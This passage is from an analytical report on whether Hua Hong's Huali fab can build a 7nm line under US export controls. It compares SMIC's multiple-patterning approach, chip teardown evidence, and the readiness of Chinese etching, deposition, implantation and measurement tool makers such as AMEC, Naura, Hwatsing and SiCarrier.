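The letters also do not show how many American machines the fab already has. It could legally buy them for its 28nm and 22nm production, and many would also work for the coarser layers of a 7nm chip. The letters do not remove installed machines, so if Huali had received most of the equipment for its first few thousand wafers by late April, they would mainly affect later expansion and Fab 8a. But if the restriction on "other materials" extends to spare parts, it could gradually affect the existing machines too.

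The letters add some evidence of a 7nm process to the March report, but it is hard to say how much. They reflect what US officials believe, and Freifeld writes that the two sites "may" make China's most sophisticated chips. The officials may have relied on intelligence, on information from suppliers or in part on the March report, which appeared about five weeks earlier. Their choice of Fab 8a suggests that they had a source besides that report, which made no claims about the site.

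Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website or in the list of five fabs that Hua Hong Semiconductor gave the exchange in May. Freifeld's sources said it was believed to be under construction. Its absence from the list makes Company A's side of the group its most likely owner, and the unnamed Company B a possible one. Fab 8a may instead be the additional fab that Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange it planned to start building in 2026. In that case, it would presumably make chips at 40nm or coarser, and US officials would have misjudged it.

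### Overseas subsidiaries and other suppliers

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the letters as an overdue first step. But he argued that they would have no effect unless they covered all shipments from American toolmakers, including those from their overseas subsidiaries. The big equipment companies operate in several countries, so if a letter covered only exports from the United States, a company could fill the same order from a factory elsewhere. Freifeld did not report whether the April letters cover such shipments.

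US law already covers some sales of this kind. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, penalised Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary for illegally exporting American chipmaking equipment to China. The US had put the customer on a trade blacklist in 2020, and Applied Materials shipped ion implanters to it in 2021 and 2022 without the required licence. The two companies agreed to pay about $252 million, the bureau's second-highest penalty ever. Using a foreign subsidiary is therefore no guaranteed way around US rules, though the penalty came years after the customer received the machines.

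McGuire's claim of "no effect" is probably too strong, because even a partial restriction can delay a project. If a fab has developed a process on one company's etching machine and switches to another model, engineers have to adjust the process and check again that the chips work. That delay would matter to a company trying to reach its first production target within eight months, even if a substitute were available.

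Freifeld reported that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with other foreign or Chinese ones. Tokyo Electron could supply some etching machines, but KLA's inspection machines would be harder to replace. Japanese and Dutch suppliers cannot always sell freely to Hua Hong, because their governments have required export licences for some advanced equipment since 2023. Chinese toolmakers face no such barrier, and the letters give Hua Hong a strong reason to try their machines. The line may therefore use more Chinese equipment than originally planned.

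### China's response and the months after April

Hua Hong did not immediately respond to Freifeld's questions. The letters arrived shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's planned May meeting in Beijing, and Freifeld wrote that they could raise tension beforehand.

On 4 June China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and destabilising semiconductor supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices" but announced no countermeasure. She was answering a question about a newer US Commerce Department step to close what the department called regulatory loopholes for chips, and she did not mention the Hua Hong letters. Xinhua did not explain whether that step concerned chipmaking machines or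 finished chips, so the step may be unrelated to Fab 6.

China continued to buy large amounts of American equipment. In the quarter that ended on 27 September, Lam earned $2.89 billion there, or 35% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). The share had been 43% a year earlier and 26% in the June quarter. Lam said that US licence rules had already reduced its Chinese revenue and might reduce it further. The figures cover the whole country and do not show whether anything went to Hua Hong, but they rule out a general halt in sales to Chinese fabs after April.

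### Stocks of foreign parts and machines

Chinese chipmakers have prepared for restrictions by buying supplies early. At the end of 2025, Huali Microelectronics held spare parts worth 299 million yuan (about $44 million), roughly half of all its raw materials. The company told the exchange that it built up the reserve to keep production going if trade friction cut off supplies. Three months later, most of the parts were still in storage.

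The parts in the reserve must be largely for foreign machines, since there would be little sense in stockpiling Chinese parts against trade friction. Huali Microelectronics makes 40nm and coarser chips, which US controls affect least. The operator of Fab 6 had more reason to build a reserve and may have done so before April, but it does not publish comparable accounts.

The listed company's half-year report describes a similar dependence. The company buys a large part of its main production equipment and raw materials from foreign suppliers, and warns that future changes in export controls could disrupt production. The warning does not mention the April letters. This omission would be strange if Fab 6 belonged to the listed company, and is easier to understand if the fab belongs to another part of the group.

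It is harder to tell how many complete machines Chinese companies have stockpiled, because the $38 billion they spent on foreign equipment in 2024 included tools for immediate use as well as any kept in reserve. According to the May reply, SMIC spent an average of 56 billion yuan (about $8 billion) a year on plant, equipment and other long-term assets from 2023 to 2025, almost as much as its revenue, and Hua Hong Semiconductor spent 13 billion yuan a year, about four fifths of its revenue. These sums include buildings and Chinese machines, and much of the money went into ordinary expansion. By the end of June 2026, for example, Hua Hong Semiconductor had installed or was installing all the equipment for 83,000 wafers per month at its new Fab 9.

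Hua Hong could also get foreign tools for its advanced fabs by moving them from its older ones. The planned sale of image-sensor equipment shows that its companies trade machines with each other, but those machines would go from Huali Integrated Circuit to the 40nm business. The filings describe no transfer in the other direction. The 2022 rule also covers transfers of American equipment within China, so moving such machines to a 7nm line at Fab 6 would require a US licence.

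## How SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV

Whatever machines Huali has in Fab 6, it has to build patterns too fine for an immersion scanner to print in one exposure. SMIC solved this problem several years ago, and it is the best comparison because outsiders have bought products containing its 7nm chips, opened the chips and measured them. SMIC relies on ASML's immersion scanners and on multiple patterning, which TSMC used for its first 7nm process. Intel has also made 7nm products without EUV, as James notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

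### Two exposures and two etches

The simplest form of multiple patterning divides one fine pattern between two masks. Suppose a layer needs wires at a 40 nm pitch and the scanner can print an 80 nm pitch. Engineers put every second wire on the first mask and the rest on the second. Real circuits are less regular, so design software has to sort the shapes between the masks. Any two shapes too close for one exposure must go on different masks, as *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains.

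In a method called litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab builds up the pattern in a hard film beneath the photoresist. It prints the first mask, etches the lines into the film and strips off the resist. It then coats the wafer with new resist, prints the second mask 40 nm to the side of the first and etches again. The film now holds both sets of lines at a 40 nm pitch, and a final etch copies them into the material below.

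Its weakness is overlay, the alignment of the second exposure with the first. If the wires are 20 nm wide, the gaps between them should also be 20 nm. If the second exposure lands 3.6 nm off target, the most IEEE's roadmap allows for the 7nm generation, the gaps alternate between 16.4 and 23.6 nm. Wires too close together can interfere with each other or short-circuit.

### Doubling and quadrupling lines with spacers

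Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error because a single exposure fixes the position of every line. To get from an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm, the fab goes through four steps:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and an etch trims each one to a width of 20 nm. These lines are temporary, and engineers call them mandrels.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick, usually by atomic layer deposition. The film coats the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
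3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. A wall 20 nm thick, called a spacer, remains on each side of each mandrel.
4. A different etch dissolves the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing.

Each mandrel leaves two spacers, so the wafer now has twice as many lines as the scanner printed, at a 40 nm pitch.

Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the first set of spacers as the new mandrels. To reach a 20 nm pitch from the same 80 nm exposure, the fab has to change the mandrel and film sizes, because the final lines can be only 10 nm wide. It starts with 30 nm-wide mandrels and a 10 nm film, which gives 10 nm-wide spacers at a 40 nm pitch. A second 10 nm film on the sides of those spacers gives 10 nm lines at a 20 nm pitch. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by chentfred, puts the method's limit at a pitch of about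 19 nm, a quarter of the finest pitch an immersion scanner can print.

No layer of a 7nm chip has a pitch as small as 7 nm. Double patterning can produce the chip's wires, which have a 40 nm pitch, but its limit is about 38 nm, so the more closely spaced fins need quadruple patterning. This lets the fab start by printing lines much farther apart. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes test wafers with lines printed at a 128 nm pitch and reduced in two rounds to 32 nm. SMIC's newest process appears to use the same starting and final pitches for its fins.

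The spacers' role depends on the layer. For fins, they protect the silicon that should remain. For wires, they can instead mark the insulating gaps, and metal then fills the spaces between them (EEJournal, 2014).

The mandrels' width must be precise. If they are 22 nm wide in the 80-to-40 example, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between 22 and 18 nm. This fault is called pitch walking, and Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* says it can reduce a chip's performance and power efficiency. A second round of spacers makes it worse, according to The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2*.

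Sophie Thibaut of Tokyo Electron presented a quadruple-patterning method that takes one exposure, two spacer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches, according to Semiconductor Digest. The deposition and etching machines must be very consistent, because small errors in the films or the mandrels cause pitch walking.

### Why the lines need cutting

Because the film coats every side of a mandrel, including its ends, each spacer forms a closed loop. But a circuit needs separate lines of many different lengths, so the fab has to expose the wafer again with either a cut mask, which marks where to break the lines, or a block mask, which marks where the etch should leave a gap.

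This brings back the overlay problem that spacers were meant to avoid, since each cut has to hit one line without damaging its neighbours. Engineers can reduce the risk by making neighbouring lines from different materials, so that an etch that attacks only one material cannot harm the line next to it, even if the cut is slightly out of place. But this requires two cut masks, one for each etch, according to SemiWiki. A layer of wires made with quadruple patterning and two cut masks therefore takes three exposures, only one of which prints lines.

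### What a teardown can and cannot show

Laboratories can see the results of these steps by examining finished chips. They buy a phone or another product, remove the chip, photograph the die and cut thin slices through it. Under an electron microscope, the slices show the fins, gates and wires in cross-section. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis did this with Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process.

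TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, used the pitches of the gates, fins and lowest wires to classify the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. A single dimension is not enough to classify a chip. For example, the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, but SMIC's process is far less dense overall than Intel's.

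Measurements can also show how the fab patterned a layer. A single 128 nm exposure, reduced to 32 nm by quadruple patterning, explains the fins SemiAnalysis found in both the Kirin 9030's processor cores and a block of memory. The fins in the cores alone could also have come from an unusual exposure with alternating spacings of 110 and 120 nm, but those in the memory follow a more complicated pattern. Small alternating differences in the width of the lowest wires also point to quadruple patterning.

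A teardown cannot show who made the machines. After TechInsights' first teardown of a SMIC 7nm chip, Abt said in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* that the analysis shows structures, materials and dimensions but gives "no way to specifically identify" the tools. A trench looks much the same whether an American or a Chinese machine etched it. The title of a TechInsights follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, therefore makes a claim that the teardown could not establish and that later reporting contradicts.

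Even the conclusion that SMIC does not use EUV is partly an inference. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning in their slices, but they do not claim to see which wavelength printed a layer. The main reason to believe SMIC has no EUV scanners is that the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

A teardown does not show yield either. Phones contain only chips that passed their tests, so a laboratory cannot know how many dies on the same wafer failed.

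### The SMIC chips that laboratories have opened

SMIC's first apparent 7nm chip was in a bitcoin mining machine. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported in 2022 that SMIC appeared to have used 7nm technology for the chip, in a process called N+1. The most advanced SMIC chips TechInsights had seen before were 14nm. Mining chips repeat one simple calculation in many identical blocks, which makes them an easier test than a phone processor. TechInsights wrote only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with smaller logic and memory cells.

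The American company Compute North was advertising the miner's "latest SMIC 7nm chip" in April 2021, long before the discovery, according to Asia Times. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that the industry had long known of tape-outs on the process. A Chinese 7nm chip can therefore be on sale for a year or more before anyone publishes a teardown.

TechInsights found the next generation, N+2, in the Kirin 9000S in 2023. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5nm process. TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. The circuits were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than those of a 5nm process, and the pitches confirmed that the process was 7nm. A phone processor combines many kinds of circuit, including large blocks of memory, so the Kirin 9000S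 was much stronger evidence of a usable process than the mining chip.

In 2025 Huawei launched a laptop whose processor, the Kirin X90, was rumoured to use a new 5nm-class SMIC process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that SMIC had made the chip with the same N+2 process as the phone chip of two years earlier. The rumoured process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 that December. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as a shrunken version of SMIC's 7nm technology that still fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

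The table gives the most detailed measurements published so far. They come from Ahmad and Wagner, who also opened a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7nm process. Most of the N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes they report. The methods for the gates and the fourth wire level are inferred from the pitch.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Likely method on N+3 |
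|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | not given | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | double patterning |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Second level (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm | double patterning |
| Third level (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm | double patterning |
| Fourth level (M3) | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm | double patterning |
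| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | – |

Above these levels, N+3's wires have pitches of 80 nm or more, which a single immersion exposure can print. Ahmad and Wagner caution that they measured the smallest features in only a few slices.

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat to build logic. Its height and the gate pitch largely determine how many transistors fit in an area. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. If N+2's cells are otherwise similar, its cell height and gate pitch imply about 93 million, close to the 91 million of the denser version of TSMC's first 7nm process.

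The measurements also show that the gate pitch shrank by almost a tenth from N+2 to N+3. Tom's Hardware had earlier taken the wording of a TechInsights summary to mean that the gate pitch and the basic shape of the transistors had hardly changed.

SMIC reached this density partly through layout. It shortens the cell by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor, whereas N6 has the contact off to one side. SemiAnalysis also found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor, while TSMC offers designers a second type with three fins for faster circuits. SMIC's narrower range probably reflects its smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software.

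Despite similar density, Huawei's chips do not match those of its main rivals, which use newer processes. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the older process and Huawei's core designs. Chips from a Huali line at the N+2 or N+3 level would have the same handicap, although an AI chip can make up for some of it by using more dies and more electricity.

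The latest chip that laboratories have opened is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026. Its two stacked dies each measure about 120.65 square millimetres, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and says the computing die uses N+3 and the cache memory die uses N+2, Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes the dies use, and no one has published dimensions comparable to those of the Kirin 9030.

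Huawei says the new chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Both numbers depend on how Huawei counts transistors, as its figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is well above SemiAnalysis's figure for the same process. Stacking also raises the density without better lithography, because it adds transistors over the same area. If Geekerwan is right about the processes, SMIC's lithography did not improve between the two chips.

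### The foreign machines SMIC used

Examining a chip does not reveal which machines made it, so what is known about SMIC's equipment comes from people. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, cited anonymous sources in reporting for Bloomberg that SMIC made Huawei's 2023 processor with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Bloomberg had reported in October 2023 that SMIC also used ASML equipment. The two American companies sell the deposition and etching machines that spacer patterning needs most.

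Some of the sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines before October 2022, when Washington banned such sales. SMIC was supplying the 7nm mining chip by April 2021, so it must have had at least one working set of machines a year and a half before the ban.

SMIC could buy ASML's DUV scanners because the restrictions on lithography long applied only to EUV. When TechInsights published its findings in 2022, the US government was still trying to stop sales of DUV scanners to SMIC, according to Asia Times. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of the immersion models in 2023.

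Chipmakers need technicians to maintain imported tools for years after buying them, and the 2022 rules restricted service as well as sales. American engineers could no longer maintain some machines in China, and Applied Materials and Lam began to withdraw staff. ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but in early 2024 Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines there.

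SMIC may have used Chinese machines alongside the foreign ones. In March 2023 Beijing reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. Koc and Hawkins judged a year later that the two toolmakers' products were still less complete and less sophisticated than their American rivals'. Nobody has published a list of the machines in SMIC's 7nm line, so the Chinese share is unknown, but the evidence shows that SMIC did not make its first 7nm phone chips with Chinese tools alone.

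### How Huali's starting point differs

| | SMIC | Huali |
|---|---|---|
| Process before 7nm | 14nm, in volume production by November 2019 | 28nm and 22nm |
| Transistors with fins | since 14nm | none in the processes its website lists |
| Foreign machines | ASML scanners; Applied Materials and Lam tools bought before October 2022 | not identified; US letters in April 2026 stopped some shipments |
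| Huawei's part | designs the phone processors that SMIC makes | partner in developing the process; possible customer |

SMIC made 14nm chips before 7nm ones, a step Huali appears to have skipped. SMIC's 14nm line was the first in China to make FinFETs, which are transistors with fins, according to *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (Shilov, 2019). SMIC could learn to form and control fins at 14nm before it had to make them at the tighter pitch of a 7nm chip.

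The fins are among the hardest parts to make. On N+3 they are about nine and a half times as tall as they are wide, and taller, narrower fins break more easily and vary more from one transistor to the next. A company that has only made flat transistors must simultaneously learn to etch such fins, wrap gates around them and pattern them with spacers. Huali may have made FinFETs in unannounced research, but it would have learned little about them from its commercial lines.

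Huali reportedly plans to go from the start of research to a working 7nm line in about two years. That would be remarkable for a company moving from 28 and 22nm without outside knowledge. SMIC had a 7nm chip on the market about a year and a half after it began volume production at 14nm, but Abt notes that it had already worked on 7nm for many years.

Huali may have had the advantage of newer etching, deposition and inspection machines than SMIC had for its first 7nm line. SMIC had to build that line with equipment it could obtain by 2022, while Huali's Fab 6, as a 28nm and 22nm plant, had another three and a half years to buy American equipment. It is not known whether Huali bought newer machines and tried them on 7nm.

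Huawei's contribution could make up for much of Huali's missing experience. Its chip designers have worked with N+2 since at least 2023 and with N+3 since at least 2025, so they know SMIC's design rules in detail. Those rules specify how close two wires may be, but not how long to run an etch or at what temperature to deposit a film. Huawei may have some of that knowledge too, since it operates its own chip plants, partly in cooperation with SMIC, according to reports cited by heise online.

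### Whether Huali adopted SMIC's process

Heise suggested, without citing a source, that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process. In June, Ahmad and Wagner went further, writing that SMIC was licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong "at the government's direction rather than by choice". They gave no source either, and their teardown could not have revealed such an arrangement. No other publication appears to have confirmed a licence.

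The hypothesis that Huali adopted SMIC's process fits what is known. It would explain how a company with no FinFET products could prepare a 7nm line within two years, and how Huawei could plan to move some AI chips from SMIC to Hua Hong. A government order would explain why SMIC would help a competitor. But Huawei could have supplied enough knowledge without a licence, and Huali could have hired engineers from SMIC or TSMC. For now, the hypothesis is a reasonable guess, but the one specific claim behind it is unsupported.

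The best way to test whether Huali's process came from SMIC would be to open a Huali chip and compare it with SMIC's. A gate pitch of 57 nm would be weak evidence, because TSMC's N6 has the same pitch. The wires on the second level are more distinctive. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 both have three of these wires for every two gates, while N6 has one for each gate. Other foundries have also used the three-to-two ratio, so examiners would need to compare the cell height, the pitch of the other wires and the size of the memory cells, which are unusually large on N+2. If all of these matched one of SMIC's processes, Huali's process almost certainly came from SMIC, but the match would not show whether Huali got it through a licence, Huawei or former SMIC employees.

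At least the later versions of SMIC's 7nm process are not simple copies of TSMC's first one, since by N+2 SMIC had its own ratio of wires to gates. TechInsights found many similarities between SMIC's earlier N+1 and TSMC's 7nm process, and heise repeats earlier reports that SMIC copied it. But foundries that use the same scanners face the same limits and tend to choose similar dimensions, so similarity alone does not prove copying.

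If a Huali chip had different dimensions from SMIC's, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that Huali's process came from SMIC. It wouldn't rule the hypothesis out, because Huali might have changed the process to suit other machines. Evidence for the hypothesis could also come from Huawei releasing the same processor from both foundries without redesigning it, or from SMIC reporting licence income from Hua Hong.

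As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a Huali 7nm chip. The lack of a teardown is weak evidence against the project, because no company is known to have put one of these chips on sale, and the prototypes from Biren's tape-out would normally stay with Biren and the foundry.

Huali could adopt SMIC's process fastest by using the same machines as SMIC, many of which are American or Dutch. Each Chinese substitute would add time, even if SMIC had shared everything it knew.

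## Chinese machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement

Chinese companies offer machines for all the main steps in a fab other than lithography. Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of some types, such as polishing machines. For others, especially ion implanters and measurement machines, the public evidence is mostly early orders and trade-show launches. SiCarrier is still the only supplier publicly linked to Huali's 7nm research.

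Much of the information comes from companies that want to sell machines or shares, so the kind of evidence they offer matters. A repeat order is the strongest evidence, because the customer has used the machine and wants more. A trial shows only that a chipmaker was interested enough to test the machine, and a trade show launch is weaker still, because it can happen without any chipmaker's interest.

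### How a fab qualifies a new machine

Before a fab uses a new machine to make chips for sale, its engineers qualify it, which means checking that it does the job as well as the machine it replaces. They first run blank test wafers and measure, for example, whether a film is equally thick everywhere and how many stray particles the machine leaves behind. They then split a batch of real wafers between the old and new machines and compare the finished chips.

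Fabs use many test wafers, both for this and for routine checks. Hwatsing (2026), which cleans used ones as a side business, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that reclaimed wafers are typically about 30% of all wafer output. It also said that machines of the same type can need different functions and settings at different steps, and that chipmakers' processes differ. A machine that passes at one step or at SMIC therefore still has to pass separately at other steps and at Huali.

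Even successful qualification is slow. Hwatsing's ion implanters were in customer trials from 2024, and the company received the first batch orders for them in 2025. Its wafer-thinning machines began passing customers' tests in 2023, but batch orders came only in 2025. On a similar schedule, a new Chinese machine would have had to enter trials almost as soon as the research began in 2025 to be ready for Huali's end-of-2026 target.

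Spacer patterning shows why a small difference between two machines matters. In the earlier example of an 80 nm pitch halved to 40 nm, the mandrels are 20 nm wide and the film is 20 nm thick. If a replacement deposition machine produces a 21 nm film, the gaps where the mandrels stood are still 20 nm wide, but the gaps in between shrink to 18 nm, because they lose 1 nm on each side. Engineers can make the gaps equal again by trimming the mandrels to 19 nm, which leaves 21 nm lines and 19 nm gaps. But an etching machine does the trimming, so it needs a new recipe and new tests, and every later step has to work with wider lines.

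A measurement machine can catch an error like this soon after it happens. Other faults, such as slight damage to a transistor, may appear only when the fab tests finished chips. If a wafer takes three months to finish, a fault in an early step can affect three months of production before anyone notices, and confirming a fix takes another three months. Replacing one machine can therefore lower yield for much of a year. No Chinese fab appears to have published how much yield it lost this way.

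Huali has no existing 7nm line to disrupt, so it could have developed its process on Chinese machines from the start. It would lose much of this advantage if it adopted SMIC's process.

Chinese fabs do not seem eager to risk testing domestic tools on active production lines. In May 2026, the founder of SMIC and the chief executive of AMEC, China's leading maker of etching machines, urged them to do so, according to NewMaxx's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* (2026). Their appeal suggests that fabs were not yet testing enough of these tools.

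### Which machines are available

The table lists the best public evidence for each step. "Advanced" is the suppliers' own word, and they rarely define it.

| Step | Supplier | Process generation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC | several; not broken down | thousands of process chambers in production |
| Etching and deposition | Naura | mature and specialty; 7nm etching in development | described as a main supplier for mature processes |
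| Deposition | AMEC | some "advanced" processes | installed machines, according to an employee |
| Deposition | Piotech | not given | trade-show launch of a new carbon film |
| Cleaning | ACM Research Shanghai | mature and specialty | described as a main supplier |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | mature and "advanced" | more than 1,000 machines shipped; repeat orders |
| Coating and developing resist | SiCarrier | 14nm and finer | trade-show launch |
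| Ion implantation | Hwatsing | "advanced or specialty" | more than 20 machines shipped; first batch orders |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier | not given | some sales to leading Chinese fabs |

AMEC has more than 8,800 process chambers in production on over 220 lines in China and abroad, according to East Money's *华虹牵手设备四龙头！* (2026). This is strong evidence that its machines are reliable, but because the total covers every kind of customer, it doesn't show that they can do the hardest steps of a 7nm process. AMEC's newest etcher cuts holes 70 to 90 times as deep as they are wide, which is a demanding job in memory chips but a different one from removing a thin film cleanly from the tops of mandrels.

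TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that Naura and AMEC were "exploring" etching systems to support multiple patterning at 7nm and beyond. The word "exploring" suggests that the systems were still in development. Both companies may have made progress since then, but neither has publicly named a 7nm logic line that uses its etchers for multiple patterning.

AMEC entered deposition later than etching. At a Shenzhen trade show in October 2026, an employee said that some of the company's film machines were already in use for advanced processes (Kong, Huang and Wang, *从“补空白”到“同台竞争”*, 2026). AMEC also plans to develop more than twenty new high-end film machines within five years, for logic chips from 7nm to 3nm and for memory. With so many still to be developed, AMEC probably cannot yet supply all the deposition machines a fab needs for 7nm.

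Other companies fill some of the gaps. At the same show, Piotech launched a carbon film that flows into narrow spaces, in two versions with different filling properties. *湾芯展首发新品密集亮相* (Liu and Hu, 2026) reports that Leadmicro launched an atomic layer deposition machine for very thin ruthenium films. Neither launch came with a named customer. Neither is evidence of how well Chinese machines deposit the even coating on the mandrels, which is the film that matters most for spacers.

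Polishing is the best-documented category. By April 2026 Hwatsing had shipped more than 1,000 polishing machines, and at the end of May it had orders for another 307, worth 6.33 billion yuan (about $930 million). It says it supplies more than 90% of the polishing machines bought by some leading Chinese chipmakers, and names Hua Hong among the customers where its share is high. Chips with FinFETs need more polishing, with 35 to 50 steps each, so Huali would have to buy more of these machines for 7nm than for its 28nm process, which uses flat transistors.

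Hwatsing sold 3.79 billion yuan of polishing machines in 2025, or about $557 million. That would be a little under half of the Chinese market, which the industry association SEMI had projected at $1.25 billion for that year, so Hwatsing's 90% does not describe the whole market. Foreign companies, mainly Applied Materials, presumably supplied most of the rest.

Hwatsing gave these figures to the exchange while seeking permission to raise up to 3.8 billion yuan. It had to answer whether it could sell the output of a new factory, so it had a strong incentive to make demand look high. But its brokers had to check the reply, and a company cannot easily fake the delivery of a thousand machines. Its claim that several leading customers have tested its best models at advanced nodes is harder to assess, because it names neither the customers nor the nodes.

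### The weakest categories

Hwatsing says ion implantation has the lowest domestic share of any type of chipmaking equipment except lithography. It cites TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies supply less than 20% of the implanters for mature processes in China and less than 5% for advanced ones. Hwatsing would benefit from a low figure, since it presents the gap as room to grow. But it also told investors that it and other Chinese makers were still in the early stages of trials and batch orders, which is unflattering.

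Hwatsing's sales support the low estimate. In 2025 it earned 108 million yuan (about $16 million) from implanters, less than 3% of its revenue from polishing machines, and it recorded no implanter revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But orders are growing quickly. Hwatsing had 24 machines on order at the end of May and can currently build up to 36 a year. The low national share doesn't rule out Chinese implanters at Huali, because a small production line could be among the first to use them.

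Those machines are high-current implanters. Hwatsing launched its first medium-current model at the October trade show, where an employee told Kong and colleagues that it outperformed foreign rivals. The machine was still in verification and had not yet gone to a customer's factory, so Hwatsing could compare its own laboratory measurements with a rival's specifications but could not yet know how the machine would perform over months of production. The company put the machine's domestic content at 95.6% and expects to reach 100% in 2027.

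For inspection and measurement, no comparable estimate of the domestic share appears to be public. Recent announcements suggest that this category is only starting to develop, and AMEC is just moving into it. State-owned CETC launched a measuring machine in October, but it is for packaging finished chips and would not help Huali check fins or wires. Skyverse, an inspection specialist, is building a plant of almost 100,000 square metres in Shanghai, according to Hwatsing. The plant's size shows that Skyverse expects many orders, but it is not evidence of how small a defect its machines can find.

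This weakness matters more since April, when US letters stopped some shipments to Fab 6, probably including KLA's. A fab with a new process and unfamiliar machines needs more measurements than usual. If Huali had to replace its measuring machines at the same time, engineers might not know whether an odd result came from the wafer or the measuring machine.

### SiCarrier

SiCarrier's parent company dates from 2021 and its main industrial company from 2022, according to corporate records cited by NetEase, which is why press reports give different founding years. The Shenzhen city government owns SiCarrier through Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. SiCarrier has research sites in several Chinese cities and recruits senior engineers from companies such as ASML and Applied Materials, Tom's Hardware reported.

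SiCarrier's relationship with Huawei is less clear. People in the industry say that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that worked on chipmaking tools, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Verdict. Huawei has denied any affiliation, as Li noted in *Huawei-tied SiCarrier guns for US$2.8 billion funding*. Both accounts could be right in a narrow sense, since former Huawei engineers could run SiCarrier's research, or the two companies could work closely together, without Huawei owning any of SiCarrier.

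The US government added SiCarrier to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cites a "significant risk" that SiCarrier would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make advanced chips by itself. The bureau published no evidence of an ownership link. In the same rule, it added Naura, ACM Research Shanghai, Hwatsing, Piotech and Skyverse, but on the ground that they aid the production of chips for military use.

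Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to sell SiCarrier anything covered by US export rules, and the bureau's policy is normally to refuse. For some other companies on the list, the licence requirement also covers certain foreign-made goods that US export controls would otherwise not reach. This extension does not apply to SiCarrier, so it may still be able to buy some Japanese or European parts. Chen (2025) reported that the company advertised its tools in 2025 as "100 per cent domestically controllable", which could mean that every part is Chinese or that SiCarrier controls the design and could replace any foreign parts.

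#### Products and patents

SiCarrier was little known until March 2025, when it presented about 30 machines, named after Chinese mountains, at a Shanghai trade show. TrendForce's *China’s SiCarrier Reportedly Seeks $2.8B in Major Fundraising Push After SEMICON Splash* (2025) lists etchers, inspection machines and several types of deposition machine among them. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair*, the company's atomic layer deposition machines work below 5nm, and its machines for coating and developing resist support 14nm and finer. If these claims hold, SiCarrier covers much of what spacer patterning requires. However, the commission is part of the city government that owns the company, and the process generations named at the launch are targets until a fab confirms them.

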